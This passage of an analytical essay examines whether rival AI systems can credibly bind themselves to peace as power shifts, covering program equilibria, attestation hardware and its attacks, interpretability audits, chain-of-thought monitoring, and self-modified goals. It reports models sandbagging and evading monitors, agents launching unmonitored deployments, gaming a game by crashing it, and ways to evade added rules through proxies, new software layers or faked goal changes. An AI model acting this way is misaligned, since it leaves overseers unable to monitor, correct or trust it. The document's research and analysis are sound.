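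In the running example, either party can secure its outside option by attacking today, and neither can force the other below that level. The theorem therefore implies that, with suitable devices, any division of the 20 rounds of output is stable if it gives the rising party at least 6.4 and the declining party at least 9.6. (Strictly, the theorem requires a finite game, so the stream of output would have to stop at some distant round.) The size and speed of the power shift don't matter, because the parties commit before it happens.

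But the theorem only shows that such devices could exist. Kalai and colleagues call their devices mathematical constructs and leave open whether anything like them is natural in real life. The theorem also doesn't determine which outcome the players will reach. In fight-or-relinquish, both players fighting is also an equilibrium. With so many equilibria, players who cannot talk beforehand would have trouble choosing matching devices, so Kalai and colleagues suggest non-binding talk followed by a binding contract.

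### A pair of programs for the shifting-power game

After the rise from 0.4 to 0.7 in the earlier example, the declining party can expect a share of 0.44 but needs about 0.453 to prefer peace. The following programs cover this shortfall by fixing the declining party's later share at 0.46. Round 0 is the current round.

```
RISING
    round 0:            give the declining party all of the output
    every later round:  give the declining party 0.46, keep 0.54
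    in every round:     do not attack unless attacked

DECLINING
    read RISING
    if RISING gives 1.00 in round 0,
       gives at least 0.46 in every later round,
       and never attacks first:
            accept the split in every round and do not attack
    else:
            attack in round 0
```

The declining party no longer has a reason to attack, for the following reasons.

1. A war today is worth 9.6 to it.
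2. If RISING runs as written, peace is worth 1 + 19 × 0.46 = 9.74. The 19 is the value today of one unit of output in every later round.
3. RISING keeps running as written after the shift, even though the rising party would then do better by fighting. From round 1 on, a war would be worth 0.56 × 20 = 11.2 to the rising party, while the agreed split is worth 0.54 × 20 = 10.8. An ordinary promise would fail at this point.
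4. The declining party has read RISING, so it knows all this in round 0.
5. It gains nothing by taking the first payment and attacking later, because after the shift a war is worth only 0.24 per round to it, compared with 0.46 under the agreement.

The rising party also has no reason to submit a different program. RISING leaves it 19 × 0.54 = 10.26. A more generous program would leave it less, and one that fails the check would start a war today, which is worth 6.4 to the rising party. The pair of programs is therefore a program equilibrium.

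In Powell's condition, R₁ is the rising party's later outside option. The program leaves R₁ at 11.2 but stops the rising party from using it. The condition then depends on the 10.8 that RISING keeps for its owner, which raises the value of peace from 9.36 to 9.74.

Only the rising party needs to bind itself here. The declining party's restraint is credible without binding code because war becomes a worse option for it as power shifts. RISING also doesn't have to read DECLINING's code, so there is no circular dependence that would require Löb's theorem or a random stop to resolve.

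That changes if striking first brings an advantage. In the earlier example, a surprise attack was worth 0.60 to the declining party, so a rising party that bound only itself would have to leave the declining party at least that much. If both programs ruled out an attack, the parties could again settle on 0.55 and 0.45. But neither could safely give up its first strike without knowing that the other had done so too. Each program would have to hold back only if the other did, which is the circular situation that FairBot and Oesterheld's program resolve.

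### What the result assumes

The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty lies in four assumptions about the programs.

1. *Each party is its program.* In Tennenholtz's model, the shared computer determines which moves the programs select, and the model takes for granted that the players then make them. If the rising party also controls a second system with different code, RISING can go on paying 0.46 while the second system attacks.
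2. *The program stays fixed for the whole game.* In round 1 the rising party would gain 0.4 rounds of output by replacing RISING with a program that attacks. If its chance of winning had risen to 0.95 instead, it would gain 4.4.
3. *The other party reads the program correctly.* DECLINING has to establish what RISING will do in every later round, including rounds in which the rising party is much stronger than it is now.
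4. *The terms cover every later situation.* Suppose RISING shares the output of the existing factories, and the rising party then builds new ones that double production. The declining party's 0.46 becomes 0.23 of the total, although by attacking in round 0 it might have won the means to build those factories itself.

The declining party does not need to be certain that these assumptions hold. If RISING failed to bind its owner, the declining party would still get 0.44 per round, so it prefers peace if it is at least 63 per cent confident that the binding will hold. After a rise to 0.95, a failed binding would leave it only 0.24 per round, and it would need to be about 97 per cent confident. The rising party can make up for some of this doubt with a better offer. If it promised 0.60 per round in that case, confidence of about 59 per cent would be enough, and the rising party would still do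 better than by fighting today.

### Commitments made in stages

RISING and DECLINING take effect in one step, before anything else happens. Kalai and colleagues thought a full theory should also allow commitments that grow gradually and that others can only partly observe. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) addresses gradual commitments for AI systems.

In the model, two agents, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource. The model divides their interaction at time T, the first moment when each knows the single program the other has committed to. After T, they credibly report their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource. If they have committed to incompatible demands, each carries out its fallback, which may be to start a conflict.

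Before T, each agent can commit to constraints on the program it will use later, without choosing the whole program. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare, for example by thinking further or developing new ways to commit. An agent might close a channel so that its rival gains nothing by rushing to lock in a high demand, though DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because the rival might do the same.

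The model drops several assumptions of the standard theory. Agents can commit at different times and in stages, and their capabilities can change. They need not be able to read each other's source code or make complicated conditional commitments. They may follow different decision theories and need not maximise expected utility. DiGiovanni also drops the assumption that the agents reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments.

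With partial commitments, the rising party would not have to write all of RISING in advance. A guarantee never to attack first and to leave its rival at least 0.46 in later rounds would be enough, and the two could settle the rest as they went along.

When capabilities are changing, the rising party has to bind itself in round 0, when the declining party has its best chance to attack. If the rising party only learns to make verifiable commitments in round 1, it can promise in round 0 to bind itself later, but by round 1 it will have no reason to do so. A system that gets better at committing as it becomes more powerful may therefore gain the ability too late to prevent a war.

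Without the assumption of equilibrium, the parties can also fight by mistake. Suppose the rising party locks in an offer of at most 0.46 while the declining party locks in a demand for at least 0.50. They then fight, although both would have preferred any later share between about 0.453 and 0.66 to war.

DiGiovanni keeps the assumptions that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information. DiGiovanni expects real AI systems to violate both, but doubts that this would change which interventions against conflict look most promising. Only two agents interact at a time, so the model leaves out reputation. It also omits the choices of human developers. Full credibility is a strong assumption for a war over shifting power. Agents in the model may not yet be able to make a particular commitment, but any commitment they do make will hold.

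### Language models in open-source games

Early attempts to play such games with real programs went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. The three best entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models have made it much easier to write programs that respond to other programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi-K2 write Python programs for both sides of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and of the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take their opponent's coins. Each program received the other's code as input. Each of the ten runs had ten matches, and after each match, both sides could inspect the other's last program and write a new one.

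Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. GPT-4o then judged what each program was written to do. The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often and were the only ones that often used feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead. Deceptive and purely self-interested agents did take some payoff from the cooperative ones, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the amount as moderate.

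They also used the average payoffs to simulate how a mixed population would change if the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff maximisers took over completely. The ability to read code therefore does not guarantee that cooperative agents will win out, even when the same model is behind every agent.

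The programs in these runs also analyzed each other's code most often in the first match and much less after that, as the agents turned to rules based on the opponent's past moves. Such rules work when players meet repeatedly on equal terms, but they would not help a declining party, whose rival has every reason to behave well until it has grown more powerful.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the best reply to an opponent's source code and then improve it with feedback from test games. They report success in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. The players in such tasks mostly want the same thing, so the results provide little evidence about bindings that a party would like to escape. They chose source code because a neural network's parameters are too many and too opaque for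 another agent to use as input. In both papers, the opponent reads code written by a language model but not the model itself, which could write different code for the next match.

Glass replaces code with plain language. Nine short documents each describe a strategy, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads two of them at a time and decides whether the first would share a sum equally with the second or take all of it. Every strategy meets every other in both roles. In the 36 pairings of different strategies, both sides shared in 19, both took everything in 8, and one shared while the other took in 9. The strategy that always takes exploited only the one that always shares, and finished last. The highest-scoring strategy shares exactly when the other would share with it.

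Four of the nine one-sided results came from a strategy that refuses to share with anyone it considers too generous, so norm enforcement also caused some of the cooperators' losses. Cooperating also required little sacrifice in this game, since with a sum of 60, a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. In the shifting-power game, the rising party loses every unit that the declining party gains. And because the judge applies each document as written, no strategy could break its commitments.

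Two other test suites let the models choose their own bindings. In *CoopEval* (2026), each model proposes a contract or a mediator, and the group selects one by approval voting. The vote is one way to choose among the many equilibria of the folk theorem. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), models bargain over contracts in forms ranging from ordinary language to executable code. These contracts are meant to show an outside authority what the agents agreed, so that it can step in. AI systems that could rely only on their own code would have no such authority.

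All these games depend on one player understanding what another's program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this separately with 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Models read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right in 88 per cent of cases, and in 84 per cent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models were less accurate on programs that involve chance. Current models would probably do better than these, which date from 2025 or earlier. But the programs were short, the test covered only ten rounds against the simplest possible partner, and the people who wrote them were not trying to mislead a reader.

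## Whether one AI system can verify what another has bound itself to

The models in these tests could often predict what a short program would do, but that is only part of verifying a binding. In the shifting-power game, DECLINING keeps the peace because it has read RISING. Reading RISING protects the declining party only if its rival actually runs that program, the program does what it seems to do, and the rival has made no other arrangement that renders it irrelevant.

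### Three things to verify

The rival has to verify that the code it is shown is the code running, because the rising party might show it RISING and run something else. A commenter in the 2017 discussion worried about this kind of faked source code.

Verification works only if the code means what it seems to mean. RISING rules out an attack "unless attacked", so other code has to determine what counts as an attack. If that code counts a routine software update by the declining party as an attack, RISING permits a war at almost any time. The declining party could inspect every line and still miss this.

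*Nothing outside the code defeats it.* A second system could attack while RISING keeps paying, even if the rising party is not lying. Suppose the rising party secretly builds such an ally with orders to attack in round 1, erases its own record of doing so, and then adopts RISING. It now intends to keep the peace, and a perfect reading of its mind would find nothing wrong, but the ally still attacks.

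The declining party needs all three conditions to hold. After a rise to 0.7, it has to be 63 per cent confident that the binding will work, so it has to be about 86 per cent sure of each condition if the three are independent and equally likely to hold. After a rise to 0.95, it has to be about 99 per cent sure of each.

The 63 per cent figure assumes that a failed binding leads only to a new bargain. If a hidden ally starts a war instead, the declining party gets 0.24 per round rather than 0.44, and it needs 97 per cent confidence even in the milder case of a rise to 0.7.

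### Whether the code shown is the code running

Engineers already have a tool for this problem called remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of what it is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which two AI systems could also use.

1. The rising party loads its program into a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip that even the machine's own operating system cannot read.
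2. The chip computes a hash of the program's initial code and settings. A hash is a short string that would almost certainly come out differently if anything in the program were different.
3. The declining party sends a fresh random number, so that its rival cannot replay an old answer.
4. The chip signs the hash and the number with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
5. The declining party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it has read.

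The declining party can then tell the expected program from a modified one without visiting the machine. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation in this way. The declining party may not even need to see the program. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests inside such hardware, so that an auditor learns the result while the model stays secret. Rivals would find this useful because a system that hands over its full code also reveals its weaknesses to its enemy.

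But the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip and its maker. One party might own the factory or be allied with the manufacturer. Whoever holds the chip might also tamper with it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reported that an attack known as TEE.fail had defeated the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, the attack also defeated Nvidia's attestation for AI chips. It requires physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design their products to withstand such attacks, and Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists them as out of scope. Rival AI systems could hardly ignore them, since the party under suspicion would normally have the chips in its own buildings. The rivals could put the machines at a site that both of them guard, though this would limit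 what either could run there.

A binding also has to last as long as power keeps shifting, but the hash covers only the program's initial state. A system that learns or rewrites itself while running soon differs from what the chip measured. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes newer designs that extend the checks beyond launch and prevent secret copying. However, it gives speeds for moving a protected program between machines only for programs with at most 16 kilobytes of state, and a large language model takes up many gigabytes.

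*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that attestation on AI chips needs more research before governments could base rules or treaties on it. One weakness it lists is that the cryptography is fixed in the hardware, so if someone breaks it, the owners have to replace the chips. In a power shift, the growing party is the most likely to break it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers attested software possibly good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. Between states, it could serve while engineers develop more trustworthy hardware. Rival AI systems look more like states than like a company under domestic regulation. Such software could also only verify how a party has used its chips, not stop the party from misusing them.

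Some alternatives do not depend on the chipmaker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing private data. These proofs still require a great deal of computation for AI models. Another method has several providers run the same computation and settles any disagreement between them. It works if at least one provider is honest. The declining party could be that provider, but only if its rival gave it the program to run. Methods that need less computation, such as comparing traces of the model's internal activity, give only statistical assurance.

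Even if one of these methods worked perfectly, it would show only which program is running, and that program might still be hostile. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) likewise argues that knowing a commercial AI agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it.

### Whether the code means what it seems to mean

RISING is a few lines long, but a current AI system's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training rather than written by hand. Sceptics therefore compare AI systems reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. Even a complete and accurate scan may not show whether the person scanned will keep a promise.

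Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) raises a similar doubt. She writes that the idea of mutually readable agents dates from a time when many researchers expected advanced AI to rest on a few elegant principles. If it comes instead from large-scale training, AI systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. They could even be worse than humans at dealing honestly with one another, because humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to cooperate, and AI systems trained in different ways would lack such a shared history.

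Wei Dai replies that the opacity may not last. He argues that a system that keeps improving itself will probably end up with a stable, explicit representation of its values, because this protects it against manipulation and accidental drift and makes it easier for others to coordinate with it. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* adds that the ability to coordinate is probably an important part of how competitive an AI system is. If so, competition would favour designs that rivals can read.

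This incentive could be strong. In the running example, the rising party gets 10.26 rounds of output after a rise to 0.7 if its binding is readable. Otherwise there is a war, which is worth 6.4 rounds to it. It would therefore give up as much as 3.86 rounds, almost a fifth of the total output to be shared, to become readable.

However, a design that only looks readable gets the same 10.26 if rivals believe it, and it can still attack. Competition therefore rewards honest designs only to the extent that rivals can already tell them from dishonest ones, which is the ability in question. Leskelä also thinks early AI systems may be bad at committing, even if they are superhuman in other ways, and that their successors may improve after deliberately redesigning themselves, but power may already have shifted by then.

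#### What interpretability can establish

Interpretability research tries to work out from a model's internals what it is doing and why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether it can expose hidden goals. The study trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it when asked. An automated auditor built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

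With ordinary conversation alone, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of investigations. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that look inside the network did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on one group of easier models, and made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from sample conversations. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence but the auditor failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

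As a rough calculation, suppose a declining party starts out 80 per cent sure that its rival has no hidden plan to break the deal. If it runs an audit that catches 58 per cent of such plans and never raises a false alarm, and the audit finds nothing, it can be about 90 per cent sure. This is enough after a rise to 0.7, if nothing else about the binding is in doubt and a breach leads only to a new bargain. After a rise to 0.95, the declining party needs to be 97 per cent sure, so its audit would have to catch about 86 per cent of hidden plans. The best tool in AuditBench reached that rate only on the models that were easiest to audit. The calculation also overstates the audit's value because it assumes no false alarms, while an auditor with ten guesses will make many wrong ones.

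More targeted work has been more successful. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted three odd objectives, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert, in each of two models. They found each objective in the model's internal activity and could suppress it completely, although they regard the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished remedy. They also relied on transcripts in which the model already showed the objective, which a rival hiding its objectives would not supply.

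The experimenters planted all of these goals through narrow additional training, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally. Asking the model directly is not a reliable alternative. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model with no planted objective falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions, including by claiming to have a hidden objective.

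Auditors can sometimes use interpretability to find a hidden goal, especially if they know roughly what to look for. They cannot yet use it to show that a system has no hidden goal, which verifying a binding requires.

#### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Developers monitor this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and a rival with access to it might do the same. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* called it reassuring that models had little control over what they wrote there.

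By September, OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. In a test reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, models had to alter their reasoning on instruction. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens, or word fragments, Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent.

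These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they do not show that it routinely hides its intentions. OpenAI found no evidence of secret reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language, and that OpenAI researchers had accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm. For a binding between rivals, however, the adversarial tests are the relevant ones, because a rising party that wants to escape its commitment has a motive to evade monitoring without being told to.

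Some evidence also supports Wei Dai's side. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training method that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's final output. The method improved monitoring in all three test models, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. A developer who wants a readable model may therefore be able to get one. But the declining party does not train its rival, so it would also have to verify the rival's training.

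### Whether anything outside the code defeats it

Neither attestation nor interpretability would expose the hidden ally, because both examine only the agent that made the commitment. Leskelä likewise notes that even if a rival could inspect an agent that had made itself fully readable, it would take a lot of work to make sure the agent had not secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. She also thinks that requiring agents to hide no relevant fact when they commit would be impossibly strict, since even tiny differences in what two agents believe could matter.

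For states, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes checking that a declared computation is what its owner claims from checking that there are no large undeclared computations. A verifier can pursue the second goal by tracking chips and data centres, which are hard to hide. This works best if the ally needs as much computing power as the party that built it. A small program on ordinary computers, designed to sabotage the declining party's defences when an opportunity arises, would be much harder to find. Protection against secret copying would not help if the ally is a different program, or if the rising party built it before the protection was in place.

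Something like this already happens when no war is in prospect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases in which a monitored agent launched new, unmonitored deployments.

### Committing without being fully readable

Apart from transparent design, the mechanisms in Leskelä's taxonomy are for agents that cannot simply read one another, and she finds a serious weakness in each.

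The agents could pool their resources to build an *arbitrator*, a far more capable system that judges whether each party means to keep its commitments but does not punish those that don't. If they build it together, each can be fairly confident that no other has biased it. But it is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. Researchers have mapped all the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, yet they still mostly cannot explain its behaviour. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing along with the agents it judges, which might use more resources than the agreements save. In the running example, a war destroys 0.2 of the output, so an arbitrator that used more than this would leave the parties worse off than fighting. Leskelä adds that the agents might need it only until they had settled their most important commitments.

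*Networks of trust* would take fewer resources. Suppose A can read B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their history. A and C can then deal with each other through B. But this only extends existing trust, which depends mostly on the agents' similarity and shared history. Trust also weakens along the chain. If each link is 90 per cent reliable, two links together are 81 per cent reliable, which is too low after a rise to 0.95.

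*Simple automatic devices* avoid the problem of reading a complicated mind. Leskelä's example is the Soviet control system that could reportedly launch a nuclear retaliation on sensor input alone. Such devices are too crude to express most agreements, and they react badly to unforeseen events. False alarms have brought nuclear powers close to launching by mistake. The intelligent agent behind the device may also have arranged the surroundings so that it can still defect. In the shifting-power game, a device might well handle the payments by sending 0.46 of each factory's output to the declining party, but building one that recognises and blocks every kind of attack is much harder.

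A party can also use *delegation*, appointing an agent whose incentives differ from its own. An owner might let a competitor into the market to avoid a costly price war, but a manager whose only task is to keep the company in the market will fight. This makes the threat to fight credible, provided the competitor believes the manager has these incentives. But an AI delegate as complex as its principal is no easier to verify. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches, but carrying out the resulting deal would probably still require a more capable agent.

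She thinks combining these mechanisms might offset some of their weaknesses, and expects verifying commitments to take few resources between some agents and many between others. The field has not moved far beyond this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) still lists mutual simulation, transparency and privacy-preserving monitoring as research directions.

### Checking a party that will soon be stronger

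In a war over shifting power, the side falling behind needs assurance that its rival has bound itself. Leskelä points out that an agent much more competent than its rival may be able to hide its intentions even if the rival can look inside it. Recent trends in language models suggest a similar problem. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they write, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models that are better at predicting text can also do more work without writing out their reasoning.

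The declining party should therefore check before the shift, while it is closest to its rival in ability and can still act on what it finds. If it discovers in round 0 that the binding is fake, it can attack and expect 9.6 rounds of output. If it finds out in round 1, after its rival has risen to 0.7, a war is worth only 0.24 × 20 = 4.8, and it would do better to accept a new bargain at 0.44 per round, worth 8.8. The rising party knows this, so the threat of discovery no longer deters it.

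A weaker party can sometimes check what a stronger one has bound itself to, even after the shift. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so the rising party could find the proof and give it to its rival to check. But a proof needs a precise statement. "RISING sends at least 0.46 of the output" can be made precise, but "RISING never attacks" is harder, because a more capable party may find ways of harming its rival that neither of them could have listed in round 0.

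An early check has the same limit, because it can test the agent only in situations the verifier can construct, and the verifier cannot construct one in which its rival is actually far stronger. An agent that keeps the peace in every test may do so because attacking would fail. If its restraint is a learned habit, even the agent may be unable to predict whether the habit would hold when an attack could succeed.

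An early check also does not cover an ally that the rising party built beforehand, or a system that does not exist yet. If the rising party grows by rewriting itself or training a new version, the declining party will never have examined the system that later has a reason to attack.

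## Whether changing an AI system's own code or goals binds it over time

The peace depends on what the rival does after it has grown, however carefully the declining party inspects it in round 0. In RISING, the rival would gain 0.4 rounds of output by breaking the agreement after a rise to 0.7, and 4.4 rounds after a rise to 0.95. A system that can change itself might prepare for this temptation by adding a rule against attacking, giving up an ability that an attack would require, or changing its goals so that it no longer wants to attack.

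### A rule added to unchanged goals

Suppose the rising party installs a check that runs before each of its actions and blocks anything that counts as an attack. Because its goals haven't changed, a way around the check is worth 0.4 rounds of output to it after a rise to 0.7. It therefore has reason to look for one as long as the search uses less output than that.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes how an AI system might get around attempts to stop it from improving itself. A ban on attacking could be evaded in the same ways. If designers block the system's access to its own machine code, he argues, a capable system will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion against changing its code, it may build proxy agents to do what it cannot do itself. It may also write a new layer of software that runs on top of the old code and makes the decisions. The old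 code stays unchanged, so anyone who checks only that code will find the rule in place even though it no longer controls what the system does.

These examples come from a ten-minute talk and do not prove that every rule has a gap. A rule could hold if finding the gap took more effort than it was worth. But the rising party writes the rule in round 0, and a more capable version of that party searches for the gap later. The party's sincerity in round 0 doesn't help either, because the later version still has the old goals and now has a reason to act on them.

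AI systems can find gaps of this kind. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which programs learned to play video games and lost reward whenever an opponent killed them. Some learned to crash the game just before they would have lost, using combinations of actions that human players would have struggled to find. The monitored coding agents in Help Net Security's report launched unmonitored deployments, which is close to building a proxy. None of these systems was trying to escape a rule it had chosen for itself, so the cases show only that a system under pressure to complete a task can find gaps its designers missed.

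### Giving up an ability

The rising party could instead destroy its weapons, or delete what it knows about breaking into its rival's computers. This also leaves its goals unchanged, so it will want the ability back once an attack would serve them. The binding lasts only until it can rebuild what it gave up.

A long delay is not enough to prevent a war. Suppose the sacrifice holds the rising party's chance of winning at 0.4 for ten rounds, after which that party recovers everything at once and its chance jumps to 0.7. In the last round before the jump, the declining party faces the same choice it would have faced in round 0 without the sacrifice, so it attacks, and the sacrifice has only postponed the war. If the rising party recovered its ability in two steps, the declining party would not attack, as with slower growth in general. The rising party should therefore give up things that it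 can rebuild only slowly, and its rival should be able to see the early stages of rebuilding.

A chip factory fits this description better than knowledge does. A system that deletes an attack method may still know that such a method exists, and might rediscover it in less than a round after growing. Someone else might also have kept a copy.

### The argument for changing goals

An agent that no longer wants to attack has no reason to look for gaps or to rebuild its weapons. The argument that changing an agent's goals binds it depends on five premises.

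1. An agent judges its actions by the goals it has when it acts. Changing its goals is one of those actions.
2. An agent therefore normally protects its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of an AI system that wants paperclips and considers wanting thumbtacks instead. It will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the old goal is likely to win.
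3. There is an exception when other agents treat it better or worse depending on what its goals are. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman. An agent could add a desire for costly revenge to its goals and then reveal the change, which might deter an attack.
4. The other agents can observe the goals at least partly. Otherwise the change would not affect how they act.
5. Once the agent has changed its goals, premise 2 applies to the new ones. It now protects the commitment for the same reason that it used to protect its old goals.

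A change that secures peace serves the rising party's original goals better than a war today would, so the party has good reason to become an agent that would refuse to attack in round 1.

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent sometimes has reason to change its goals as well as its behaviour, because others respond to the goals themselves. This answers the objection that if the new behaviour is better even by the old goals, the agent could just behave that way and leave its goals alone. Their example is a villain with a brain scanner who threatens to shoot anyone who fails to change what they want. Like the villain, though with better motives, the declining party has to look at what its rival wants, because a sincere rival and an insincere one both hand over the first payment in round 0.

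This answer also shows how much the argument depends on premise 4. At round 0, a rising party that plans to fake the change and attack after a rise to 0.95 expects 14.44 rounds of output, compared with 10.26 if the change is real. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI system would serve its old goals better if it could fool the others. They expect systems to put effort into making real changes credible, but other systems can't rely on that effort alone.

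Premise 2 is open to doubt. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His argument best fits a system whose goals are explicit and consistent. A system with vague or conflicting goals might not protect any of them well, including a recently added commitment.

Miller and colleagues expect an AI system that quickly becomes the most powerful agent around to leave its goals alone, because it no longer has to care how others treat it. The rising party therefore has to change its goals while its rival is still dangerous. Miller and colleagues also say that the ability to rewrite goals weakens reputation as a reason to keep promises. An agent that publicly breaks its word loses less, because it can rewrite itself to become trustworthy again. And if everyone knows that such a change is possible, refusing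 to make it looks like an admission of bad intent.

### What the new goal would have to be

"Wanting to keep the deal" could mean several things, some of which would prevent a war better than others. Miller and colleagues suggest a strong dislike of breaking one's word. In the running example, this dislike has to outweigh 0.4 rounds of output after a rise to 0.7 and 4.4 rounds after a rise to 0.95. If the rising party can also dictate terms after the shift, the dislike has to outweigh 4.4 rounds even after a rise to 0.7, because the party could then cut its rival's share from 0.46 to 0.24 without a war. The extra 0.22 per round is worth 4.4 rounds of output.

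The rising party could also start to care about its rival's share. After a rise to 0.7, it gains 0.4 rounds by attacking and its rival loses 4.4, so it prefers the agreed split if it values its rival's output more than about 9 per cent as much as its own. After a rise to 0.95, the figure is about 52 per cent. Because war is destructive, the figure would not exceed 57 per cent even if the rising party were certain to win.

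This works if the declining party keeps proposing the splits. If the rising party proposes them and cares about the declining party even slightly less than itself, it would still rather keep each unit of output than give it away. It therefore offers only the 0.24 that the declining party could get by fighting. Peace is then worth 1 + 19 × 0.24 = 5.56 to the declining party in round 0, far less than the 9.6 from a war, so it still does better by attacking.

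A general commitment to honesty would cover both attacks and underpayment, but an agent might not want one. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI system defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If everyone knows the system cannot lie, its silence reveals that the castle is weak, and the attacker destroys it. If everyone knows it can lie, the attacker learns nothing and only raids the fields. If the defender loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, the honest system loses 5 on average and the one that can lie loses 2. Rival AI systems would probably prefer narrow changes tied to one agreement, though these leave more situations uncovered.

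### When the agent changes its goals again

An agent that changed its goals once for strategic reasons may do so again. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goals to value both products equally. They then meet a more powerful system that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

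Suppose a war would leave the allies with 30 units each of paperclips and thumbtacks, while joining the newcomer would bring 100 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. The allies' goals weight the two products equally, so joining scores 50 and war scores 30, and they join. The former paperclip maximiser has chosen each change voluntarily but ends up with goals that treat paperclips as bad.

The AI system could have avoided this by adding a clause to the first change that barred any further change to its goals unless that change was also an improvement by its original ones. Miller and colleagues think an AI system might do this every time. But a clause that serves the old goals can make a partner worry about how easily those goals might return. The declining party would want any later change to be an improvement by the new goals too, and ideally to require its own consent.

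Competition could weaken the commitment even without a threat. Miller and colleagues point out that, other things being equal, one would choose an ally who gives 51 per cent of its concern to its friends over one who gives 50. If many systems compete to survive and none has better technology, each can gain a little by giving up more of its other goals to please the rest. The systems could agree on a limit, but a system that had promised to keep half its weight on making paperclips might secretly lower that share to please one neighbour, in a way only that neighbour could see. In a coalition, the rising party's commitment to the declining party could be one of the goals it gives up.

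### What "irreversible" can mean for software

Someone could usually undo a change to software. Deleting a file does not delete its copies, and even if every copy were gone, the old goals might be simple enough to write down again, as "Make as many paperclips as possible" is.

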